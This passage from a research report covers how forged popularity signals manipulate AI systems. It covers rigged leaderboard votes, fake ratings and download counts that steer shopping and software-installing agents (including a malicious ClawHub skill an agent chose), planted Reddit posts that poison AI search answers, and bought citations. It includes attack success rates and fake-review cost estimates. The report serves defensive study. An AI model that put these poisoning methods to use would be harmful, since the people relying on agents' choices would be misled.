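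Focusing on accounts may still be the better way to make attacks expensive, if Arena can make accounts hard to replace. It can look for people whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. Huang and colleagues found that this catches an attacker who votes at random when the target model isn't in the contest, but not one who follows the public ranking in those contests. They suggest adding small random errors to the published scores so that anyone who copies them makes recognizable mistakes, but this also makes the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

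Min and colleagues tested three defenses:

- **Suspending repetitive voters.** Some attackers skip every contest without the target. Suspending anyone who did the same thing 100 times in a row removed 80% of their gain. Voting at random avoids this rule.
- **Looking for unusual voting patterns.** This caught random voters and one version of the attack that uses every contest. But when that attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%.
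- **Discarding surprising votes.** The strictest version ignored any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacks still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten with the loosest filter. This rule also discards honest upsets, so it would make strong models look even stronger.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified logins and a limit on how many contests people can view without voting. The limit would hinder attackers who skip contests until a particular model appears, but not those who vote in every contest. They also suggest looking for people whose votes always help the same model, though this pattern would be harder to spot if an attacker spread the votes over many accounts.

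An operator that tests its ranking with simulated fakes could publish how many undetected fake votes it would take to change each of the top places. Readers would then know which leads are too small to trust.

### Arena's current rules and record

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in September 2025 it added a filter to remove votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026, Arena began applying its checks for leaked model names more consistently. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into contests. More genuine votes should increase the number of fake votes an attack needs.

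Arena told Huang and colleagues in January 2025 that it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. Its changelog from August 2025 to October 2026 lists no confirmed vote rigging either. This is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because a changelog isn't a record of security incidents and a careful attacker's votes would look normal. An anonymous forum user claimed to have made over $10,000 by rigging votes and betting on the result. Arena's team disputed that such an attack would work, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

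### Genuine votes and selective testing

The clearest confirmed breach of Arena's expectations came in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customized to appeal to human voters. The breach involved no fake votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 contest results for the public to examine and said it would add the downloadable version of the model.

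*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticized Arena for letting developers privately test several versions of a model before release and publish only the best result. The researchers also objected that Arena showed some companies' models to voters more often, which gave those companies more data, and that it retired some models without saying so. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta, Google, OpenAI* called the ranking "frequently manipulated" by powerful companies. The complaint was about genuine votes, though that wording could suggest fake ones. Some of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the ranking.

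Publishing only the best result can raise a score even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,400 and the random error in each test has a standard deviation of five points. A developer who tests ten copies and publishes the highest score will report about 1,408 on average. Singh and colleagues tried a similar experiment on the real site and found they could gain by submitting two identical models and withdrawing the lower score.

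LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing models before release had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could test several versions. It argued that the bias from choosing the best result disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It also said that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users.

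The argument about new votes is correct when a model's advantage comes from luck. If the model in the example gets as many votes after release as before, its average advantage falls from eight points to four. If Arena counts only the new votes, the advantage disappears. Under its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels such a model's score "preliminary" until the model has enough votes cast after its release.

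However, new votes don't remove the advantage of learning what voters like, even if those votes are honest. Arena shares conversations from these private tests with the developer, who can use them to improve the model. A company that tests more versions can therefore tune its model more closely to Arena's voters.

The Decoder reports that Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to keep every tested version visible and limit how many each company could submit. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, but it still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before release.

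## Testing an AI agent that chooses by ratings and download counts

An AI agent that shops or installs software starts with a request, such as "find me a good stapler". It searches a shop or software registry and gets a list of options, each with a name, a description and often a price, a rating and a count of reviews or downloads. The language model reads the list as text and outputs its choice, and the agent then adds the product to a cart or installs the package.

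Most models already favor popular options, so an attacker can sway the next agent that reads a page by changing "120 downloads" to "12,000 downloads", without retraining the model.

### BiasRecBench

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether false or irrelevant information can stop a model from choosing the best of five options. Their March 2026 benchmark, BiasRecBench, has 200 cases each for online shopping, selecting research papers and hiring.

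The researchers controlled the gap in quality so that every case had a right answer. In shopping, the best product met all the customer's requirements, and each of the others missed a minor one, such as the preferred brand. In paper selection, the best option was an accepted paper that reviewers scored above 7, and the others were borderline rejections with scores of 5 to 6.

They then added a false popularity claim to one of the worse options, such as "#1 Best Seller" or "Over 100k+ Sold" for a product, or 12,000 GitHub stars for a paper. The table shows how often each model still picked the best option.

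| Model | Shopping, no claim | Shopping, false claim | Papers, no claim | Papers, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% | 92.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 55.5% | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 66.5% | 94% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71% | 85% | 69% |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 25.5 points in paper selection. The study reports drops of 18.5 to 24.5 points in shopping, but its two accuracy figures for Gemini 3 Pro differ by 28.5 points. Most of the lost choices went to the option with the false claim. For example, GPT-4o's shopping accuracy fell by 19.5 points, and it chose the falsely labeled product 15.5 points more often.

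In one case, a customer wanted a stainless steel pan for deep frying. DeepSeek-R1 first chose a pan whose layered construction spreads heat evenly. When another pan gained best-seller labels, the model chose that one instead, and its reasoning included the labels.

False claims had roughly half as much effect on GPT-4o when the prompt included a warning to make up its own mind before looking at what others think and to check claims of authority. The loss shrank from 19.5 points to 8.5 in shopping and from 8 to 4.5 in paper selection.

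False information may matter less when one option is clearly better. In a hiring test, GPT-4o chose among candidates judged on education, experience and skills. When the best candidate led on only one, an instruction hidden in a rival's résumé cut accuracy by 23.5 points. When the best candidate led on two, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher whatever the researchers added. But the test included no popularity claims, so the result may not apply to false sales counts.

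BiasRecBench is also limited because its claims were in a product's title or description, where a seller could have written them, and because some of its labels, such as "Amazon's Choice", are endorsements rather than counts. Its figures for individual models are rough, too. Gemini 3 Pro's shopping accuracy before any manipulation ranged from 72% to 94% between tests.

### Ratings and review counts in simulated shops

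In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products at a time. They randomly changed the products' prices, ratings, review counts, badges and positions to see how this affected what three models bought.

They described the choices with a formula that extends Arena's from two options to eight:

P(product chosen) = e^U ÷ (sum of e^U for all eight products)

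U is a score that rises with the product's rating and falls with its price. It also includes the term b × ln(number of reviews), where b is 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. Multiplying the number of reviews by k therefore multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by k^b. The table applies the formula to a product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

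| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Ten times as many reviews | 22% | 38% | 26% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |

The row for ten times as many reviews is accurate only if the formula holds for such a large change. Doubling the reviews would let a seller raise the price by 17% to 37%, depending on the model, without losing sales.

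Sellers can profit from these effects by buying fake reviews. Suppose the $25 product from the earlier cost example has 100 ratings averaging 4.25 stars. Sixteen fake five-star reviews would raise the average by 0.1 and cost about $310. If 1,000 shoppers used GPT-4.1 and the product's share of their purchases rose from 10% to 20%, the seller would earn about $800 more. If only 57% of the fakes survived, the seller would need to buy 29 for about $560, still less than the added earnings.

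Rounding can further reduce the number of fake reviews an attack needs. If 100 ratings average 4.24 and the shop rounds to one decimal place, shoppers see 4.2 stars. Two fake five-star reviews raise the average just above 4.25, so the page shows 4.3.

A forged count can also help a product indirectly, by moving it up the page if the shop sorts its results by popularity. All three models favored the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and they still favored certain positions when they received a plain data list instead of a web page.

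The effect of a rating also depends on how else the options differ. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models a famous skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical ratings, prices and review counts. The models recommended the famous brand in all 670 valid trials. But an invented brand won half the time once it had a rating 0.075 stars higher or 1.6 times as many reviews. At the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o mini chose the invented brand over the famous one 92% of the time, while Claude Sonnet did so only 22% of the time.

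Real new brands, however, start with fewer ratings than established ones. In an example that Chu and Hou give from ChatGPT, the famous brand's moisturizer had about 187,000 ratings. A new rival would need about 300,000 to have 1.6 times as many, so it is usually easier to fake a slightly higher average rating.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people who chose between the same pairs of products. A higher rating made 14 of the models 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect on people was only 5 points, which could be due to chance. A shop that relies on its experience with human customers may therefore underestimate how much agents respond to fake ratings.

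The researchers also added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim of more than 50,000 buyers. They tested ten messages in all, including discounts and expert recommendations. The average effect on GPT-5 was 13 points when the products' ratings and prices differed and 53 points when both were equal. Popularity claims are probably most dangerous when an agent has little else to distinguish the options.

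In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the strength of claims in money. They added a sentence making a claim to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Measuring how often the model chooses a product can hide how strong a claim is, because that percentage can't go above 100%.

For GPT-4o, a claim to be the best-selling model with over 10,000 customers was worth about 13% of the price, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A neutral sentence was worth 2%, although GPT-4o chose the product with either sentence nearly every time when prices were equal. For Claude Sonnet, the 10,000-customer claim was worth 1.8%. A claim of 100,000 customers was worth 21% for GPT-4o and 8% for Claude Sonnet.

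### Sellers' own praise

A seller can praise a product without forging anything, and this calls for different remedies than forgery does. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) studied praise without numbers in the descriptions of software tools. In the main experiments, two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools for a task. Combining four kinds of praise, such as "world-class" and "popular", raised the praised tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. Praise for popularity alone raised it by 16 to 18 points.

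The praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the better-described tool had a numerical limit too low for the task, such as a maximum of 3 email recipients when the task required 120, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 51% of the time with the praise and 16% without it. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

The best remedy was to have the registry list each tool's limits in separate fields and remove the sales text. GPT-5.4-nano then chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49% when the registry mixed praise and limits in prose. In an earlier, exploratory study, a general warning about commercial partners worked on only one of five models.

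None of this removes a forged download count, because the registry publishes that number. Moving it to a separate field might make it more prominent. Detectors of persuasive text have a similar gap. The detector in *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) caught 90% to 96% of two kinds of manipulated listing while wrongly flagging 1.2% of honest ones. But it is instructed to treat a plain field such as "4.3 stars, 500 ratings" as normal, so a forged count would probably pass.

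There is less evidence about the latest models. In these experiments with popularity numbers, the newest models tested from the largest developers were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, used buyers running on newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but hid usage counts from them.

The buyers chose among real data-collection tools by reading descriptions that other AI agents had written. These seller agents' only goal was to get their tools selected more often. With four of the five seller models, the buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions looked alike. The share of Amazon questions that the chosen tools could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Newer models can still choose badly when every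 description makes the same claims, but their response to forged counts needs to be tested separately.

### Two forged counts on ClawHub

Two security tests in early 2026 took place outside a laboratory, using ClawHub, the registry of add-on skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. A skill can run code with access to the user's files and accounts.

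In January, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a harmless test skill called "What Would Elon Do" on ClawHub. It was advertised as helping people make decisions like Elon Musk but displayed a message that they had been hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. O'Reilly inflated its download count to over 4,000, which put it at the top of the download charts. He told The Stack that ClawHub had neither limited the rate of downloads nor checked whether they came from the same person.

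Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users* reports that 16 developers in seven countries downloaded the skill within eight hours. The accounts describe people choosing the skill, not agents choosing it on their own. O'Reilly told 404 Media that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had quickly begun releasing fixes, and that O'Reilly had contributed some too.

The second case is in *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort. By March, ClawHub's normal download route limited how often one user or internet address could add to a skill's download count, but Silverfort found another route that skipped these checks. The company published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, with hidden code that reported each user's name and network domain. It then added more than 20,000 fake downloads, which put the skill at the top of its category.

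The skill ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. This is a count of runs, so the number of people who installed it could be much lower. Silverfort describes users finding and installing the skill, but doesn't say how many let an agent choose for them.

In a separate test, Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars. The agent picked the malicious skill and said it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. This shows how a forged download count can reach an agent through a search score even if the agent never considers the count. But Silverfort did not report testing the same skill with an honest count, so the agent might have chosen it anyway.

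Silverfort reported the flaw on March 16, and the OpenClaw team fixed it within 24 hours. ClawHub also scans skills for malicious code, since fixing the counter doesn't make them safe. But Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that remained available between February and May 2026, including two that stole data from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts, and ClawHub announced further screening with NVIDIA in June.

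Fake GitHub stars could mislead a coding agent in much the same way. Posts planted in search results can also mislead an agent, but through text instead of a number.

### A paired test

A defender can measure the effect of a forged count by giving the agent the same list twice and changing only that count. The test needs realistic requests and a saved copy of the listings, with the buying or installing step switched off.

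For each request, the defender first decides which option is best without looking at popularity. For software, this could mean running each package on the task and checking its code. The defender then raises the count of a worse option to a level an attacker could afford, and leaves its name, price, description and position unchanged. The forged number should appear where the agent normally sees it.

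Suppose 200 requests each offer two options, and the agent makes these choices:

| | Forged count: chooses better option | Forged count: chooses worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Real count: chooses better option | 134 | 40 |
| Real count: chooses worse option | 6 | 20 |

Accuracy falls from 174 out of 200, or 87%, to 140, or 70%. The cases that matter most are the 40 that switched to the worse option and the 6 that switched back, since the other 154 didn't change. The net effect and its standard error are:

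effect = (40 − 6) ÷ 200 = 17 points

standard error = √(40 + 6 − (40 − 6)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 3.2 points

The true effect is therefore probably between 11 and 23 points. The defender should also run the unchanged lists twice, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If 6 choices switch each way without any forgery, the 6 that switched back in the main test are probably noise.

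Using 200 different requests is better than repeating ten requests 20 times. Buecheler and colleagues ran over 113,000 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, so their results are weaker evidence about other products than you might expect from the number of trials.

The defender should also run each pair of lists once with the promoted option first and once with it last, and examine the two sets of results separately. In tests by Buecheler and colleagues, one small model chose the first option about 97% of the time. Averaged over both orders, such a model would choose each option about half the time and appear unaffected by forged counts, even though it was choosing mostly by position.

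The defender can test forged counts of different sizes, such as twice, ten times and 100 times the real count, to find out how much an attacker must spend to sway the agent. If the agent always chooses the promoted option, the defender can raise that option's price, as Buecheler and colleagues did, to measure the strength of the effect. For free software, the defender could instead make the promoted package progressively worse at the task.

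In a second round, the defender should change the download count in a private copy of the whole registry and let the agent run its own search. If the agent ignores the count in a fixed list but picks the promoted package after a search, the weak point is the search ranking, and a warning in the agent's prompt won't fix it.

The test needs repeating after each change of model. When Allouah and colleagues switched from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top row.

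### When a count is worth reading

Hiding every count from the agent would stop forged counts from influencing it directly, but would also remove useful evidence. Suppose one product has a rating of 4.8 stars from 3 reviews and another has 4.6 from 3,000. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, the first average could easily be off by 0.6 stars, and the second by only 0.02. An agent that sees only the ratings would choose the first product, even though its 0.2-star lead could easily be due to chance.

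Download counts also help spot malicious packages with almost the same name as a popular one, since a very low count is a warning sign. They are less helpful for judging whether a tool suits a particular task. In *Toolflation*, each data tool was its vendor's most used one for the platform, yet four of the ten Amazon tools answered none of the questions.

An agent that can't see popularity counts may also rely on something worse. In Chu and Hou's tests, models chose the famous brand when everything else was equal. When Wang gave two models identical listings, they chose a tool 72 percentage points more often when it was listed first. A genuine difference in reviews or downloads would have been a better reason to choose in both cases.

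A rough calculation can show when an agent should use download counts. Suppose two options look equally good, and the one with the higher count is better 65% of the time when the counts are honest. An attacker forges the count in a share f of choices, always to promote the worse option. An agent that follows the count then picks the better option (1 − f) × 65% of the time, while an agent that ignores it and guesses does so 50% of the time. Following the count is better than guessing as long as f is below about 23%.

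Choosing by popularity works for staplers, where a wrong choice costs a few dollars. It fails for software that could steal passwords, because the harm from one malicious installation can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of slightly better choices. An agent that installs software should therefore use download counts only to choose among packages that have already passed a security check.

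## Checking AI search for planted endorsements and bought citations

A shopping agent reads ratings and counts from a list, while an AI search tool reads web pages, including forum threads, and writes an answer that links to a few of them. Anyone who can post on the pages the search tool reads can plant praise for a product there without faking ratings or counts.

### From a post to an answer

A search engine first has to index a post, which means storing a searchable copy. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an AI search tool usually turns a user's question into search queries, and the search engine returns candidate pages. The tool then ranks these pages for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes an answer from the best ones. AI companies publish few details, so outsiders have to guess where popularity signals affect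 this process.

| Step | Documented | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Some tools cite new posts within a day | Whether posts with many votes enter the index sooner |
| Retrieval | Google uses links to rank web pages, and Google Scholar uses citation counts to rank papers | How much either affects what an AI tool finds |
| Ranking | AI agents tend to cite results from more popular websites | Whether they consider votes on a particular post |
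| Summary | In tests, models favor sources with more followers | How often live tools show the model such counts |

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the pages that agents cited with all the pages their searches returned, and found that the cited pages tended to come from sites higher in Tranco, a popularity ranking of websites. But *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines link to less popular sites, on average, than traditional ones do. A site's popularity is also a poor guide to a post's popularity, since a new comment on Reddit may benefit from Reddit's standing before anyone has voted on it.

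Votes on the post itself could still help. Liu and colleagues found that new Reddit accounts need karma from other users' votes before they can post freely. Votes also move a comment up its thread. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) note that text near the top is more likely to be kept when a tool shortens a long page. They therefore expect fake upvotes to help attackers, but didn't test them.

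### Companies posting on Reddit

404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported in June 2026 that r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Its moderators said companies were flooding the community with posts meant for AI search engines to find.

A moderator later gave 404 Media an example for its article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone had asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After several comments, the person added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

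These reports are good evidence that moderators face a serious problem, but neither article measures whether the posts changed any AI answers. Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them.

### Thirteen words on one page

Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to measure the effect on answers. They tested three open-source "deep-research" systems, which run many searches and then write a report. Whenever a search returned a chosen page, the researchers added about 13 words to the short excerpt the system saw, without putting anything fake on the real web. In one case, they added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, to the excerpt from a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The system's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

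The attack works across many questions because related searches often return the same pages. One of the systems found the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly what users will ask. The overall success rate is:

share of runs that find the altered page × share of those runs whose report names the fake product

The table gives the results for 176 questions on 11 topics, with one altered page per topic.

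| System | Found the altered page | Named the fake, if found | Named the fake overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38% to 51% range highlighted in the paper's summary applies only when a search has found the altered page. An ordinary user's risk on these topics is closer to the figures in the last column.

Even the figures in that column may be too high for short comments on real sites, because the researchers put their words directly into the excerpt. A real search engine chooses which words to show and might leave out the planted ones. In a second test, the researchers avoided this problem by adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The planted text was at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, but 18% to 31% of reports still named the fake.

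Some fakes were much easier to promote than others. When a search found the altered page, a fake roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but a fake cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. In a separate test of 460 questions about supplements, Co-STORM found the altered pages only 22% of the time and recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

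The researchers attacked only the three open systems, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, though 404 Media describes the study as covering the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. For the commercial systems, the researchers could only count citations. User-written sites supplied 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. The attack might therefore work much less often on OpenAI's system, though that system may read forum pages it doesn't cite.

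### The invented protocol

Liu and colleagues recorded which websites ten AI search tools cited most, then posted articles on nine real websites where ordinary people can publish. One set of articles described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for protecting spacecraft fuel tanks. Another gave an opinion about AI replacing junior programmers, and the third promoted an invented keyboard. All the articles included made-up statistics so that the researchers could recognize their own text in an answer.

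| Subject | Tools citing it within a week | Answers citing it | Answers repeating its details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns leave out tools that never cited the articles and the days before a tool first cited one. Across all the answers that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated its details.

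Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, summarizes the result as four English-language tools citing the concept while other topics "mostly didn't land". That summary is right for the first three subjects. ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity all cited the protocol, but only Perplexity cited the opinion and none of the four cited the keyboard. But the researchers then tried ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, with three posts each. Nine were each cited by at least one tool, and about five of the ten tools cited a typical subject. The remaining subject seems to have failed because the tools misread its name.

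This is strong evidence that a few posts can define a subject nobody else has written about. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, because a tool asked about an invented protocol has no honest pages to compare with the posts. A citation doesn't mean the tool endorsed the claim. After Perplexity first found the protocol articles, it cited them in 37% of its answers but never repeated their details. An answer that cited an article to question it would still count as a citation.

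According to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote another invented research topic, and 13 articles appeared on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, the Chinese AI tool Doubao cited one of the articles and repeated its details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

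### Does it take a crowd?

One page was sometimes enough to plant a claim in these experiments, none of which used fake votes. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* describes how a BBC reporter published an article on a little-visited personal site, naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Claude didn't. The claim was easy to plant because hardly anyone else had written on the subject.

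Altering more pages helps an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues altered three pages instead of one, the share of reports naming the fake rose from 31% to 41% for Co-STORM and from 22% to 33% for OmniThink, partly because a search is more likely to find at least one of three pages than one particular page. The choice of site can matter more than the number of pages. In five comparisons by Liu and colleagues, a single article on a frequently cited site always appeared in AI search before a matching article on a rarely cited site. In the most extreme case, the tools ignored 40 posts on a self-hosted blog for a week.

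Once a model has the pages, repetition can sway it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts about invented people and organizations. Most models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, and all of them tended to favor accounts with more followers. But when two social media accounts each gave the same information, the models chose it over the government's version, and they did much the same when one account gave it twice. When the researchers attributed a single copy to both accounts, the government's version usually won, which suggests that the number of copies mattered more than the number of people behind them.

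A single source can also outweigh a consensus by looking rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed. In one example, the consensus estimate of customer retention was about 82%, while one analyst reported 49% with an impossibly small margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the margin looked suspicious but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%.

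Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that Zhang overstated the problem in telling 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) also suggests this, because all 12 models in its comparison of travel sources gave Reddit less weight. But giving Reddit less weight helps little if a Reddit comment is the only page that answers the question.

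Detecting fake votes could remove some planted comments from the top of a thread and make it harder for new accounts to earn karma, but it wouldn't catch a company that posts one plausible sentence from an established account without using fake votes.

### Buying academic citations

Citations are the popularity signal most likely to matter when someone asks an AI tool about science, and Google Scholar's counts have been easy to inflate for years. In an experiment published in 2014, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas put six fake papers by an invented author on a university website. Google Scholar counted the papers' references, which added 774 citations to 129 real papers. For *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues created a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations for $300. At $6 each, the citations cost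 more than GitHub stars but much less than most fake Amazon reviews.

Language models also seem to favor highly cited papers. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba and colleagues (2024) removed the references from recent machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. Its suggestions favored highly cited work even more than the original references did. But GPT-4 relied on its training data and was not given citation counts, so it probably favored papers that were mentioned often in that data. Fifty bought citations in obscure journals would add little to those mentions.

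A model that reads a citation count during a search might respond differently. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how models respond to a journal's h5-index, the largest number h such that h of its papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. The index influenced their judgments, but buying citations for one paper would barely change it. In the BiasRecBench tests, a false claim of 12,000 GitHub stars made models worse at choosing research papers, which suggests that a forged citation count could too.

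Nobody appears to have shown that buying citations for a paper changes what AI tools recommend. Researchers have bought citations and have separately found that models favor well-known papers. Testing the link directly would require raising a real paper's citation count and then checking whether AI tools recommend it more often. A safer first step would be to run the paired test for agents on a list of papers, with a forged citation count in place of a download count.

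An attacker may not need citations. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI research systems found a planted dataset in 84% of runs and drew false conclusions from it, without caveats, in 50%. The systems did better when told to be more careful, but much of the improvement came from searches that happened to miss the dataset.

### Remedies

Thirteen articles from one marketing firm amount to one endorsement, so an AI search tool should try to count independent origins instead of pages. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical text on different sites, posts that appear within minutes of each other, and accounts that suddenly change subject. They haven't tested how well these clues work.

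Honest sources also agree with one another, which makes planted agreement hard to spot. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for an answer that several retrieved documents push a model toward. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of clean searches, depending on its settings, and in over a third of those false alarms the flagged answer was correct. Counting origins also doesn't stop a single planted comment unless the tool requires a second origin before recommending an unfamiliar product. That rule would have blocked Sol Azteca, but would also block a real restaurant that only one person has reviewed.

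Weighting sources by provenance, meaning where they came from, has a different weakness, since it can't separate planted text from honest text on the same site. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defense that gives untrusted documents a provenance score of 0.1 and unknown ones 0.5. This works in its experiments because the planted documents are labeled as poisoned. A planted Reddit comment would carry the same label as every honest comment there.

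Showing the model the label and leaving the judgment to it isn't enough either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Gemma-4-31B adopted a search tool's results 66% of the time without a label, 65% with a label naming Reddit, and 64% with a low-reliability warning.

The tool could instead ignore user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them and found that the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score mostly measures how well the model writes, so it may not reflect the loss of firsthand experience. Blocking seems worthwhile for questions about medicine or investments, where a bad answer can do serious harm, and less so for restaurants. But blocking eight sites would be too few, because among the 20 websites that each tool in Liu and colleagues' study cited most, about 13 on average let ordinary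 users publish.

Filters for strange wording are unlikely to help, because the planted sentences in Zhang and colleagues' tests were slightly more fluent than real comments. Telling the model to check its sources has mixed results. When Pradhan and Goley asked models to verify the statistics, most of those that trusted impossible figures less also trusted valid ones less, by a similar amount. Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Its reliance on the lone source fell by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid, on a scale where 1 means following that source completely.

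Showing uncertainty is the easiest remedy, and it works even when the tool can't tell whether a comment is fake. Instead of calling Sol Azteca "highly recommended", the report could have noted that the only support was one recent Reddit comment. Showing the comment's likes as well could backfire. *SoulSeek* (2026) describes a prototype that lets an AI search tool use likes and comments, and users trusted its results more. One participant considered comments more genuine than likes because they take more effort to write, but fake comments are cheap to buy too. It would be safer to show the date of a claim and the number of independent sources behind it.

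## Searching transaction records for wash trades

Trading volume is a popularity signal too, because people tend to trust a busy market. One person with two accounts can easily inflate it through wash trades, selling the same thing back and forth. Researchers who study these trades often have better records than those who study fake votes. Many cryptocurrency markets run on blockchains, which publish every trade, and hackers once leaked an exchange's internal files showing which account was on each side of a trade. Defenders could try adapting the tests that worked on these records to votes, stars and downloads.

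### Why traders fake volume

*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that CoinMarketCap, a website that lists cryptocurrency exchanges, ranked over 260 of them almost exactly by reported volume. A good rank brings customers, and for 20 of the unregulated exchanges in the study, CoinMarketCap referred more visitors than any other website. Cong and colleagues estimate that faking 70% of volume, such as by reporting $10 million in trades when only $3 million are real, raises an exchange by more than 25 places, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 46.

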